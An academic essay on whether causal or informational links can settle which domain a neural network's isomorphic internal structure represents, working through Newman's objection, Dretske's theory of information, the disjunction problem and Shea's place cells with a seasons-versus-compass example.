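# Can causal history fix what a neural network's internal structure is about?

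## Why matching structure leaves the target open

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units, and training sets the strengths of the connections between those units. Researchers often find that the activity inside a trained network has a structure resembling something outside it, such as the months of the year or a map, and they tend to say that the network represents that thing. But the same structure can resemble several things equally well. Philosophers noticed this problem in the 1920s, and almost immediately proposed that a structure is about whatever stands in the right causal relation to it. Whether this solution works for neural networks is still an open question, and it is hardest to answer for networks trained only on text.

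### Internal states and next-token training

An *internal state* is the pattern of activity in part of a network while it processes an input. If the part is a layer of *n* units, the pattern is a list of *n* numbers, which is also a point in a space of *n* dimensions. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains structure inside a network in terms of relations between such points. Two points can be close together or far apart, and the step from one point to another can have the same length and direction as the step between a different pair. In one early language model, the step from the point for "man" to the point for "king" roughly matched the step from "woman" to "queen".

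A language model's internal states come from *next-token training*. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The training algorithm gives the network the beginning of a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The algorithm then adjusts the network's connections to make the token that did follow more probable. Over a large body of text, these adjustments produce a network that continues passages much as people do. The adjustments depend only on which token came next. As Williams points out, if most writers complete a sentence falsely, a network that does the same does well. Many developers later adjust the network further, using human reviewers' preferences between answers.

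A *text-only model* is a language model whose training inputs and outputs are all text. It has no camera or thermometer with which to observe snow directly.

Text can nonetheless produce a good deal of order inside such a model. The internal states for the twelve months, for example, lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced this circle to a regularity in writing. How often two month names appear near each other depends, to a good approximation, only on how many months apart they are. They proved that in word-embedding models, which give each word one fixed point based only on such pair frequencies, this regularity makes each month's coordinates a series of sines and cosines of its place in the year, and the largest pair of coordinates traces a circle. The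 large language models they examined showed much the same shape.

They also erased every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics of English Wikipedia, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" occur more often with some months than with others, and a handful of these seasonal words was enough to restore the circle. They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects the frequency of many words at once.

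The derivation of the circle uses only the distances between positions on the cycle. Any words with the same pattern of frequencies would yield the same circle, whatever they stood for, and rotating or flipping the circle would change nothing in the mathematics. This leaves open whether the model represents the year, even though the circle looks like a good case for saying that it does.

### What it is to have the same structure

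A *structural representation* is a set of internal states that represents a domain at least partly because relations among the states mirror relations in the domain. Maps are the usual comparison. The relations on the two sides need not be of the same kind. For example, Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* mentions sea charts on which one patch is a darker blue than another exactly when it stands for deeper water.

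The exact version of this idea is *isomorphism*, whose definition the mathematician Max Newman restates in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). A set *A* with a relation *R* has the same structure as a set *B* with a relation *S* if there is a one-to-one mapping *f* from *A* onto *B* such that *R*(*x*, *y*) holds if and only if *S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) holds. In other words, the members of the two sets can be paired so that two members of *A* stand in *R* exactly when their partners in *B* stand in *S*. Newman's example is a society of four people who can be placed in a ring so that each knows the two people beside them but not the one opposite. Its structure is a cycle, the same as that of four dots on a circle with lines between neighbours.

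Matches in real networks are less exact than this, so some theorists require only a weaker match, such as a homomorphism, which preserves relations but may map several elements to one. In *Structural Semantics*, Johnson (2002) bases a theory of mental representation on homomorphism and calls the resulting difficulty "the uniqueness problem": a set of mental states always maps onto more than one external system, so the mapping cannot determine which system the states are about. Requiring exact isomorphism rules out some of these systems but still leaves more than one.

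### Four states and two targets

Suppose a network has four internal states, *s*₁ to *s*₄, and cycles through them in order. Here are two ways to pair these states with things in the world.

| Internal state | Seasons | Compass points, clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | winter | north |
| *s*₂ | spring | east |
| *s*₃ | summer | south |
| *s*₄ | autumn | west |

Both mappings preserve the relation "next". State *s*₂ comes next after *s*₁, just as spring comes next after winter and east after north. The same holds for the steps from *s*₂ to *s*₃ (spring to summer, east to south), from *s*₃ to *s*₄ (summer to autumn, south to west), and from *s*₄ back to *s*₁ (autumn to winter, west to north). Where one state does not come next after another, neither do the matching seasons or directions. For example, *s*₃ does not come next after *s*₁, nor summer after winter, nor south after north. Each mapping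 is therefore an isomorphism.

The *target* of an internal structure is the domain or thing it is about. A *rival target* is a different domain that fits the structure equally well. If a cycle of four states is about the seasons, the compass points are a rival target. Inspecting the cycle further cannot rule them out, because the seasons and the compass points are isomorphic.

Even if the domain were fixed as the seasons, matching structure would not determine which state stands for which season. The mapping could start anywhere, with *s*₁ as summer and *s*₂ as autumn, and still preserve "next". It could also run backwards, with *s*₁ to *s*₄ as winter, autumn, summer and spring, if the relation in the world is "the season before" rather than "the season after". Each of the 24 ways to pair four states with four seasons preserves some cyclic relation among the seasons.

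Seasons and compass points differ in many other ways. For example, summers are warm, but south is not warm in itself. A network with further internal states for temperature and day length would have a structure that fits the seasons but no longer fits the compass. Such differences can rule out accidental rivals, which is probably why the months on their circle look so convincing. But they help only if something limits which relations in the world may count, which was the subject of Newman's paper.

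### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell defended a causal theory of perception, on which unperceived events cause people's experiences, or percepts. He assumed that different percepts have different causes. If a listener hears notes as higher and lower, then the physical stimuli must also form a series of some sort, although the listener cannot tell what the stimuli are like in themselves. Russell concluded that people can learn only the structure of these causes from physics, so they "know the equations, but not what they mean".

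Newman replied that on this view people know next to nothing about the external world. The claim has the form "there is a relation with respect to which the world has structure *W*", and a claim of that form is true of any collection with the right number of members. For example, we can pair a teapot, a bridge, the planet Mars and a sneeze with *s*₁ to *s*₄ in any order, and say that one of them "follows" another whenever its partner follows the other's partner. This is a relation in the logician's sense, a list of ordered pairs, and it forms a cycle. So saying that the four things have a cyclic structure adds nothing to saying that there are four of them. Adding internal states for temperature or day length does not help, since the same construction works for a structure of any complexity.

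The teapot's relation looks like a cheat. But Newman showed that it doesn't help to count only "real" relations and exclude "fictitious" ones, whose only property is to hold between the pairs on a list. Suppose we want a relation that joins one of four things to each of the others and joins no other pair. We can name the first thing *a* and the others *α*, *β* and *γ*. Then "has a name from a different alphabet" is such a relation, and it is real, though silly. A defender of Russell would have to say that some relations are important and others trivial, but there is no basis for ranking relations if we know only which pairs they join.

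Russell conceded the objection in a letter to Newman of 24 April 1928, which Demopoulos and Friedman quote in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. He admitted that his statements about knowing only structure "are either false or trivial", and explained that he had not really meant them. He had always assumed that unperceived events can overlap with percepts in space and time, and that one could travel from event to overlapping event, in a finite number of steps, across the whole universe. People perceive overlap directly, so it anchors the structure at the perceptual end.

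Newman had ended his paper with nearly the same thought, that one would have to admit direct knowledge of a relation he called "causal proximity". He was wary of this, because once one non-structural relation was admitted, it was unclear why others should be excluded. Demopoulos and Friedman are also dissatisfied, because Russell's theory didn't explain how anyone could know such a relation beyond percepts. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) extends the objection to all causal theories of perception.

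How much of this carries over to a network depends on how one reads Newman. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, separates two readings. On one, people can learn from Russell's physics only how many things there are. On the other, they can also learn the whole pattern of relations among the objects (the structure up to isomorphism), though not which objects they are. The seasons and the compass illustrate the second reading. Both have real cycles, but their shared structure doesn't determine which of the two a network's internal structure is about.

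Newman also drew a distinction that favours the causal reply. He thought it was easier to choose between two domains with the same structure than between two relations on one domain, because one interpretation of physics involves people's percepts and its competitors do not. For example, choosing between seasons and compass points means choosing a domain, while choosing between "the season after" and "the season before" means choosing a relation. A network has no percepts in Russell's sense, but it has inputs, and those inputs have a causal history. If causal links can help fix what the network's structure is about, they should at least be able to settle the choice of domain.

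*Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, gives a different reply to Newman's objection, arguing that structural similarity can fix content if the system uses the relations that match. Williams illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Neurons may differ slightly in hue, and their hues may happen to mirror something outside the skull, but no process in the brain responds to hue, so the match doesn't affect what the brain does. This requirement rules out many irrelevant correspondences, but it doesn't settle whether a network represents the seasons or the compass points. A network that steps from *s*₁ to *s*₂ could use that step to name either the season after winter or the direction a quarter turn clockwise from north. Williams therefore also requires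 that the match explain the system's success at its tasks. He identifies those tasks by looking at training, so this reply depends on causal history too.

### What a causal answer would have to do

If an internal structure is isomorphic to two domains, can the origin of the network's inputs determine which one is the structure's target?

Suppose two networks start with identical connections. One receives readings from a thermometer and a light sensor over many years, and the other receives readings from a compass on a ship that keeps turning clockwise. By chance, the two streams of numbers are the same, so training produces exactly the same four-state cycle in both networks. If the first network's states are about the seasons and the second's are about directions, the difference lies wholly outside the networks, in where the numbers came from. Anyone who holds this view must still explain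 which relation to the source matters and why it should bear on what the states are about. Fred Dretske's theory of information offers one candidate for the relation. A compromise would tie only a few states to their sources and let structure determine what the others are about.

Whether the network represents anything at all is a separate question. Facchin distinguishes the "status question", why a state counts as a representation in the first place, from the "content question", why it represents this target and not that one. Answering the content question presupposes that the state is a representation, and the grounds for the two answers may differ. Someone who thinks the four states represent nothing has no rival targets to choose between.

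Williams distinguishes representing something from understanding it. In a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable, learns the statistical patterns in two English speakers' messages, and eventually answers in place of one of them without any experience of the coconuts they discuss. Bender and Koller's conclusion was about whether such a system understands language, whereas Williams uses the octopus to ask about representation. One can hold that a fuel gauge represents the level in the tank without claiming that it understands fuel.

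For a text-only model, the statistics of words are another rival target. Williams observes that the model's internal states might match the colours only because they match the statistics of colour words, which mirror the colours. The work by Karkada and colleagues gives an example with the months. The circle inside the model fits the year, but it also fits the pattern in how people write the names of the months, and only the writing went into the network.

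## Information: what a state indicates about its source

The network with the thermometer and the network with the compass have the same four-state cycle and differ only in where their inputs come from. The philosopher Fred Dretske defined information as an exact relation between a state and its source, and this relation could make the difference in inputs matter. On his view, information exists whether or not anyone notices it. For example, tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in the woods, and light from a distant star carries information about the star's chemical make-up. Dretske hoped to use information to explain how minds interpret things, so his notion of it couldn't already assume an interpreter.

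### Dretske's definition

In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a summary of his 1981 book, Dretske holds that a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given *r* and *k*, but less than 1 given *k* alone. Here *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. In this strict sense, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left only if its reading makes this certain.

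Dretske illustrates the role of *k* with chess. A player learns that her opponent's knight is not on a particular square. If she already knows that the knight must be on either that square or one other, the news also carries the information that it is on the other square, but not for someone who doesn't know this.

A signal usually carries many pieces of information. For example, a signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. But no signal carries false information, because *s* must be *F* if the probability of its being *F* is 1. Dretske says that false information is not a kind of information.

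The probability must also rest on a law, not on coincidence. Suppose Dretske's thermometer reads 72°F, and both his room and yours happen to be at 72°F. The reading carries information only about his room, because the thermometer would read the same if your room were freezing. Likewise, the two networks' input streams match by chance, so the states of the network with the thermometer carry no information about the ship's heading.

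No instrument would meet this standard if every conceivable failure counted. A voltmeter's spring might weaken, for example, or someone might tamper with the meter. Dretske replies that it only makes sense to talk about information against a background of stable conditions, which he calls *channel conditions*. He gives their failure a probability of zero, much as people call a refrigerator empty without counting the air molecules in it. He admits that the choice of which conditions to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. For the first network, these conditions would presumably include a working thermometer and undamaged connections.

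### Chains and the Xerox principle

Dretske insisted on certainty for several reasons. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a fruit is ripe and the information that it is sweet, but not the information that it is both. Each could have a probability of 0.91 while the probability of both was below 0.9. With that threshold, someone who knew that a bag held 94 red balls and 6 white ones would also have the information that a ball drawn at random was red, without knowing that it was.

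The reason that matters most for networks is that information passes along chains. Dretske's *Xerox principle* is that if *C* carries the information that *B*, and *B* carries the information that *A*, then *C* carries the information that *A*, just as a perfect copy of a perfect copy preserves everything in the original. In the first network, if a sensor reading carries the information that it is winter, and *s*₁ carries the information that the sensor gave that reading, then *s*₁ carries the information that it is winter, however many layers lie between the sensor and the state.

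The principle fails when the probabilities are below 1. Suppose each link in a chain passes on the right one of four alternatives with probability 0.91 and spreads its errors evenly over the other three. The probability of the right alternative is about 0.83 after two links and about 0.46 after ten, compared with 0.25 for a blind guess. Dretske thought that such losses would make the flow of information impossible. Patrick Suppes replied in *Probability and Information* that we should expect decay along a chain in the real world. Suppes seems right about real chains, but then we need a measure that can register partial loss.

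### How information differs from causation and from mutual information

A signal can have a cause without carrying the information that this cause was present. In one of Dretske's examples, someone sees Jimmy at the door. If the person at the door could have been his twin brother Johnny, the observer's visual experience does not carry the information that Jimmy is there, even though Jimmy caused the experience.

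A state can also carry information about something that has no effect on it. Suppose the first network's sensors are in Oslo. The Earth's tilt makes it summer in Sydney when it is winter in Oslo, so a state that carries the information that it is winter in Oslo also carries the information that it is summer in Sydney, even though Sydney's weather has no effect on the sensors.

Causation alone would also pick out too many targets. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, points out that a dog causes a person's "dog" representation, but so do the dog's ancestors and the photons that strike the retina. A theory has to specify which of these causes the representation is about.

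*Mutual information* is the measure that Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication supplies. It gives, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The roll of a fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of uncertainty, and a report that always gave the right number would remove all of it. A less reliable report would remove less. The formula is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

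where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* at the start and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known.

Dretske stresses that this is an average over all the signals a channel can transmit, whereas a piece of information belongs to one particular signal. We can average the amount of information in two messages, one about a grandmother's stroke and the other about a daughter's wedding, but we can't average what the messages are about. For the same reason, mutual information does not show which state goes with which season. If a second network's *s*₁ went with summer as reliably as the first network's went with winter, and so on for the other states, the mutual information would be the same. To find the pairing, we have to look at the conditional probabilities used to calculate the mutual information.

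### How information could break the tie

Dretske's definition suggests the following argument that a network's causal connections can settle what its structure is about.

1. The network's internal structure is isomorphic to two domains, so the structure does not favour either of them as its target.
2. The internal states carry information about the elements of one domain and none about the elements of the other.
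3. When structure leaves the choice open, the target is the domain that the states carry information about.
4. So the target is that domain, and the other one is not.

The argument is valid, and the seasons and the compass points show how its first premise can be true. Whether the second premise is true depends on the network's surroundings. It is true of the network in Oslo if the only rival target is the heading of a ship in a distant sea.

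That leaves the third premise, that information settles what a structure is about. Dretske connects the two because information is already selective in the way that thoughts are. Suppose that, by accident, all the spheres in some region are plastic. A neural state there can carry the information that an object is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic, just as a person can think that it is spherical without thinking that it is plastic.

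Artiga and Sebastián object in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that any state with causes and effects carries information about them, yet most such states represent nothing. This is a good objection to the idea that carrying information makes a state a representation, but here information is only needed to decide between candidates for what a state represents.

### Season and wind in bits

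Real networks make mistakes, so suppose that when *s*₁ occurs it is winter with probability 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the other three seasons. The other states are just as reliable about their own seasons. The compass points never change, so we need a variable that ranges over them, such as the direction the wind blows from. Suppose the four seasons are equally likely, and so are the four wind directions. Uncertainty about either is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

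Given a state, the season has one value with probability 0.9 and three values with probability 0.0333 each. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 3 × 0.0333 log₂ 0.0333 ≈ 0.14 + 0.49 = 0.63 bits.

The states therefore carry 2 − 0.63 ≈ 1.37 bits about the season.

If the wind is independent of the season, each of the four directions still has probability 0.25 whatever the state. The remaining uncertainty is 2 bits, so the states carry 0 bits about the wind, even though their cycle fits the compass perfectly.

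But winds often do vary with the seasons. Suppose the wind takes the direction paired with the season (north in winter, east in spring, and so on) with probability 0.7, and each other direction with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the wind doesn't affect the network in any way of its own. When *s*₁ occurs, the wind can be northerly because it is winter and the wind follows the season, or because it is some other season and the wind happens to come from the north. The probability is

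0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64.

The remaining 0.36 divides evenly over the other directions, 0.12 each. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.64 log₂ 0.64 − 3 × 0.12 log₂ 0.12 ≈ 0.41 + 1.10 = 1.51 bits,

which leaves about 0.49 bits about the wind. The season itself carries only about 0.64 bits about the wind, so the states could not have carried more than that.

| What the state relates to | Probability of the paired value, given the state | Mutual information | Paired value carried in the strict sense? |
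|---|---|---|---|
| Season | 0.90 | 1.37 bits | no |
| Wind, independent of season | 0.25 | 0 bits | no |
| Wind, following the season | 0.64 | 0.49 bits | no |
| Season, if the states never erred | 1 | 2 bits | yes |

As one would hope, the states have more mutual information with the season than with the wind in both cases. But when the wind follows the season, the states also carry some information about the wind, so the argument's second premise is false. The argument then needs a weaker second premise, that the states carry more information about one domain than about the other, and a stronger claim, that the states are about whichever domain they carry more information on.

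The strict definition is less helpful. *s*₁ sometimes occurs in every season, so it rules none of them out. So in the strict sense the states carry no information about the season, despite the 1.37 bits. If the states never erred, *s*₁ would carry the information that it is winter. It still would not carry the information that the wind is northerly, even if the wind followed the season 99 per cent of the time.

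### Error and the disjunction problem

According to *Information and Content*, a theory of content must allow representations to be wrong and distinguish between contents that are equivalent by law or logic. The strict definition has trouble with both requirements.

Errors raise the first problem. Suppose the network's only error is to go into *s*₁ on cold days in early spring. Given *s*₁, it is certain that it is winter or spring, but not certain which, so in the strict sense *s*₁ carries the information that it is *winter or spring*. If that is also what *s*₁ represents, then its occurrence on a frosty April day is not a mistake. This is an example of the *disjunction problem*, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed against Dretske and other causal theorists: whatever produces a state by mistake becomes one of the things the state is about.

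One could try to avoid this problem by counting frosty April days as a failure of the channel conditions. Their probability would then be zero, and *s*₁ would carry the information that it is winter. But the target would then depend on which conditions we decide to call normal, so the pragmatic element in Dretske's account would fix the target, as causal history was supposed to do.

Dretske's own answer, in 1981, was to separate the learning period from what comes afterwards. While a child is learning what a bird is, adults show her birds and other things and correct her, until some structure in her head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later calls an airplane a bird, the same structure occurs without that information, and she has a false belief. Dretske compares this to a patch of blue ink on a map, which means water even if a careless mapmaker has put it where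 there is only dry land.

For this to work, learning has to establish a link to birds and nothing else. Artiga and Sebastián report wide agreement that the disjunction problem comes back within the learning period. In the example, if no frosty April day occurred during training, *s*₁ occurred only in winter. But such a day would have produced *s*₁, so training had already linked *s*₁ to winter or frosty April days.

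Fodor proposed a different solution, *asymmetric dependency*, and refined it in 1990 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Theories of Mental Content*). On this view, mistakes depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. A cow on a dark night makes someone think "horse" only because horses do, while horses would make her think "horse" even if cows never did. For the network, this seems to give the wrong target. Winter days and frosty April days both produce *s*₁ because they are cold. Neither one's link to *s*₁ depends on the other's, and both depend on the link between cold and *s*₁. This suggests that *s*₁ is about cold weather, unless the network also uses the light sensor to tell winter days from frosty April days.

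### Targets that always occur together

Dretske accepts that if two properties go together by law, no signal can carry information about one without carrying information about the other. For example, any signal that carries the information that a liquid is water also carries the information that it has oxygen atoms in it. He argues that we can still tell that a child has learned about water and not about oxygen by testing her on things such as rust, which contain oxygen but are not water. She doesn't respond to them, so she has learned to respond to the features of the signal that go with water.

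This answer requires a test case that has one property without the other. Winter in Oslo always coincides with summer in Sydney, so no such case exists. The network's states carry 1.37 bits about the seasons in either city. The same problem arises when matching structure alone, because the mapping for Sydney is the mapping for Oslo shifted by half a year.

In the standard philosophical example, from W. V. O. Quine, wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached rabbit part, and vice versa. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, explain why this is a serious problem for Fodor, whose later theory identified content with information. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" differ in meaning, since a whole rabbit is more than a part of one. But rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always occur together, so the two terms carry the same information,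 and no theory that uses information alone can distinguish their meanings.

Fodor's solution was to look at which inferences a speaker accepts. In Brook and Stainton's version, a speaker who means *rabbit* by "rabbit" will never accept "that is a rabbit and a front half of a rabbit", because nothing is both a whole rabbit and the front half of one. If she instead means *rabbit part* by "rabbit" and *part of the front half* by "front half of a rabbit", she will sometimes accept the sentence, because an ear is both.

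The test assumes that she means *and* by "and", and it is not obvious that this assumption is legitimate in a theory based on information. A participant in the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* traces the rabbit objection to Gary Gates's paper "The Price of Information", and thinks Gates made a good case that neither Fodor's solution nor its most plausible variants can work. A more important difficulty for networks is that Fodor's repair brings structure back into the informational theory, because which inferences a system accepts depends on how its states relate to each other.

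A theory can separate Oslo from Sydney more simply, however, by requiring a causal link as well as information, since Oslo's winter affects the sensors and Sydney's summer doesn't. This requirement doesn't help with rabbits, since it's hard to see how light could reach the eye from a rabbit without reaching it from the rabbit's visible parts.

### Recruitment by learning

Dretske returned to the problem of error in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, reconstructs the account with an animal that has an internal unit that becomes active when a cow is present, and sometimes when a horse is. Strictly, the unit indicates only *cow or horse*. When it is active, the animal sometimes fetches a milking stool. This succeeds with cows and fails with horses, and the successes strengthen the connection between the unit and the fetching. The unit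 thereby acquires the function of indicating cows, and so represents cows. When a horse later activates it, the animal misrepresents the horse as a cow.

On this account, learning *recruits* the unit because of what it indicates. Dretske distinguishes the *triggering* cause of an action, which sets it off on a particular occasion, from its *structuring* cause, which explains why a given internal state leads to that action at all. Here the triggering cause is the unit's physical activity. The unit's past correlation with cows is a structuring cause, since it explains why the unit leads the animal to a milking stool and not to a saddle.

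Training a neural network is a similar process. Rupert himself lists *backpropagation*, the usual method for working out how each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it, among the kinds of processing that can turn an indicator into a mental representation. So suppose that training connects *s*₁ to an output that switches on the heating in an Oslo greenhouse, and that the feedback is positive only when it is winter. Out of 1,000 occurrences of *s*₁, the earlier probabilities give these numbers on average:

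| | North wind | Other wind |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 630 (positive) | 270 (positive) |
| Other season | 10 (negative) | 90 (negative) |

The feedback follows the season every time, including the 280 occasions when winter or a north wind came without the other. Success therefore explains the connection through winter, and the wind plays no part in the explanation even though it is northerly 64 per cent of the time. This improves on mutual information, which could only rank the wind below winter. Because recruitment does not require probability 1, the 100 occurrences outside winter now count as errors.

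But recruitment can only be as specific as the feedback. If heating the greenhouse on a frosty April day also keeps the plants alive, and the feedback registers this, then the successes correlate with *cold* rather than *winter*, and nothing in the network's history would make *s*₁ on that day an error. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner sees a persistent tension between assigning determinate contents and leaving room for misrepresentation in all theories that locate content in an agent's evolutionary or learning history.

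Targets that always occur together also remain a problem. Every time the heating worked in an Oslo winter, it was summer in Sydney. Sydney is excluded if we say that the heating worked *because* Oslo was cold, but that is a causal explanation, and counting successes doesn't supply one.

### Choosing the most strongly related target

Other theorists dropped the requirement of certainty. The weakest replacement would require only a positive correlation. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, note that if a belief has every content it is positively correlated with, misrepresentation is obviously possible. In the example, though, *s*₁ raises the probability of winter from 0.25 to 0.9 and the probability of a north wind from 0.25 to 0.64, so positive correlation alone would give it both contents.

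Chris Eliasmith and Marius Usher therefore compare the candidates. Eliasmith's *statistical dependence hypothesis* is that neural responses are about whichever causally related set of events has the highest statistical dependence with them, over all stimulus conditions. Eliasmith (2005) adds that content also depends on how later processing decodes the responses. Usher proposed a similar theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), on which a concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, whatever did cause it on a given occasion. Artiga and Sebastián state Usher's two conditions for a state *Rᵢ* to represent *Sᵢ*:

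- *P*(*Rᵢ* | *Sᵢ*) > *P*(*Rᵢ* | *Sⱼ*) for every other candidate target *Sⱼ*;
- *P*(*Sᵢ* | *Rᵢ*) > *P*(*Sᵢ* | *Rⱼ*) for every other state *Rⱼ*.

*Sᵢ* must make the state more probable than any other source does, and the state must make *Sᵢ* more probable than any other state does.

Winter and *s*₁ pass both tests against the rivals considered so far. The probability of *s*₁ is 0.9 in winter, 0.033 in any other season and 0.64 when the wind is northerly. The probability of winter is 0.9 given *s*₁ and 0.033 given any other state. The theory also deals with the simple version of the disjunction problem. Suppose *s*₁ occurs throughout winter and on one spring day in ten. Its probability is 1 in winter but only 0.55 in *winter or spring*, so *s*₁ is about winter, and its occurrence in spring is an error. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, regards such errors as part of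 the normal operation of a noisy brain, so they don't require a malfunction. Because Usher, like Eliasmith, also requires a causal link, the theory excludes the seasons in Sydney.

However, some rivals do better than winter. Suppose the 10 per cent of winter days that fail to produce *s*₁ are all mild. Then the probability of *s*₁ is 1 on a freezing winter day and 0.9 in winter generally, so the theory selects *freezing winter day*. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of droneflies, which are harmless but look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. A predator's "bee" state could be equally probable given either insect, and if bees evolved to look less typical, the state would be more probable given a dronefly. Usher's first condition would then make the state about droneflies. But droneflies are harmless, so a predator that represented them would have no reason to avoid them.

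They also object to the requirement that a single state be best. Suppose the network in Oslo has a second set of four states that match the seasons with probability 0.92. Under this requirement, *s*₁ no longer represents winter, because one of the new states makes winter more probable. Brains often represent the same thing twice, as when vision and hearing both track a moving object, and artificial networks do so to a greater degree. If each layer receives only the output of the layer before, no layer can carry more mutual information about the season than an earlier one. A theory that counts only the best state would therefore tend to imply that the earliest layers represent the season and later ones do not.

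Usher's theory also gives causal history a smaller role than Dretske's does. Suppose that, after training, someone disconnects the network in Oslo from its sensors and connects it to a ship's compass that supplies matching numbers. On Dretske's account, *s*₁ still represents winter, because learning recruited it for winter, and it is now wrong roughly three-quarters of the time. On Usher's account, it now represents the ship's heading. Usher defends this with an experiment on monkeys, in which neurons came to respond to cats during training and then to another feature, such as long legs, after the task changed. He thinks it more natural to say that these neurons now represent animals with long legs.

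The most serious difficulty is that a state nearly always depends more closely on near (*proximal*) causes than on far (*distal*) ones in the same causal chain, so the theory tends to make the state about the near ones. Artiga and Sebastián call this the wrong distality attribution problem. Suppose that all the network's errors come from the sensors, so that its states always match the sensor readings. The states then carry 2 bits about the readings and 1.37 bits about the season. Usher's first condition favours the readings, since the probability of *s*₁ is 1 given its own reading and only 0.9 given winter. His second condition compares states, and both the readings and the season meet it. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of a brain area that responds to faces, which the theory would treat as representing earlier activity in the visual system, or things that look like faces.

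Eliasmith excludes anything that the system's own computations link to the state. This might rule out the sensor readings, if they count as part of the network's computation. It does not rule out the temperature of the air around the sensors, which is still more closely connected with *s*₁ than the season is. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that a theory should appeal to a state's function, and they doubt that information would then add much. Their doubt goes too far for the problem of isomorphic targets, because information still rules out the ship's heading and an independent wind, neither of which is on the chain that leads to the network. The season, the air temperature and the sensor reading are all on that chain, so information does not settle which of them the state is about.

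Heemskerk's *How Informational Teleosemantics Works* (2024) combines information with function in an account called maxMI. Functions first narrow the candidates to items in the environment that could explain the capacity under study, and the representation is about the candidate with which it shares the most mutual information. If the capacity is heating a greenhouse at the right time of year, the season is a candidate but the sensor's voltage is not. Heemskerk's functions don't depend on a system's history, so the candidates depend on which capacity needs explaining. For a network trained only to predict the next sensor reading, that capacity might be no more than predicting readings.

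## Combining causal links with structure

An informational theory can rule out the ship's heading as what the Oslo network's states represent, but it does not use the fact that these states form a cycle. On such a theory, four unrelated states with the same correlations would represent the seasons equally well. Other theories use causal links to tie at least some internal states to the world, and use the relations among the states to determine the rest of what they represent. These theories differ on how much the structure determines.

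### What the dimensions stand for

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that a concept gets its content from its position in a space. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), his critics Fodor and Lepore explain the view with a system that recognises faces. Each face is a point in the space, and faces that look alike are close together. Each dimension stands for a feature that affects how alike faces look, such as the width of the nose. Churchland thought a realistic space for faces would need at least twenty dimensions.

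Fodor and Lepore object that closeness in the space only means similarity once we know what the dimensions stand for. If one dimension stood for the weight of the face's owner instead of the width of the nose, closeness would no longer predict which faces look alike. So something has to give the dimensions their content, and it can't be their position in a further space, because the dimensions of that space would raise the same question.

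As Fodor and Lepore read him, Churchland came to accept that causal relations with the world give the dimensions their content. They then ask why he should apply this account only to dimensions. If a dimension stands for redness because red things affect it, why doesn't the representation of dogs stand for dogs because dogs affect it? Positions in the space would then not be needed to determine what representations are about.

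Churchland also relied on Laakso and Cottrell's method for measuring how similar the activity of two networks is, even if the networks differ in size, connections and inputs. Fodor and Lepore reply that this measures the wrong thing, because the dimensions it compares are the networks' units, and similar patterns of activity across units need not have similar contents. The thermometer and compass networks are an extreme case. Their connections and activity are identical, so any such measure would count them as perfectly similar. Churchland would have to say that their states have the same content or appeal to where their inputs came from.

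But the question about dogs has a good answer if some states have content without any causal link of their own. The best-known candidates for such states come from research on rats.

### Place cells

A *place cell* is a neuron in the brain's hippocampus that is active mainly when the animal is in a particular place. One cell might fire when a rat is in the top right corner of a box, and another when it is halfway down the left side. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses place cells to show how correlation and structure can play different roles in determining what a representation is about.

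Correlation determines which place each cell stands for. A cell stands for a corner, for example, because it fires when the rat is there and because this correlation helps explain what the rat achieves, such as learning to pull a lever there for food. This doesn't depend on how the cells are related to each other, and their arrangement in the brain doesn't match the arrangement of the places.

The relation that matters is *co-activation*. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, probably because the rat has often moved from one place to the other. When the rat rests, the cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes and no longer depend on where it is. Some sequences correspond to a route the rat is about to take, towards a place where it has found food before or can see food now. The evidence suggests that rats plan routes this way. In Shea's simplified version, the brain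 runs through several sequences that lead to the food, and the rat follows the shortest one. This gets the rat to the food quickly only because cells that activate each other stand for places that are close together.

Shea therefore says that co-activation represents nearness. He sets three conditions for a match between relations to give content in this way:

- Processing in the system must respond systematically to the relation among the internal states.
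- The relation in the world must matter to what the system does.
- The match must directly explain how the system performs its *task functions*. These are outcomes that it reaches from a range of starting points, and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has reinforced.

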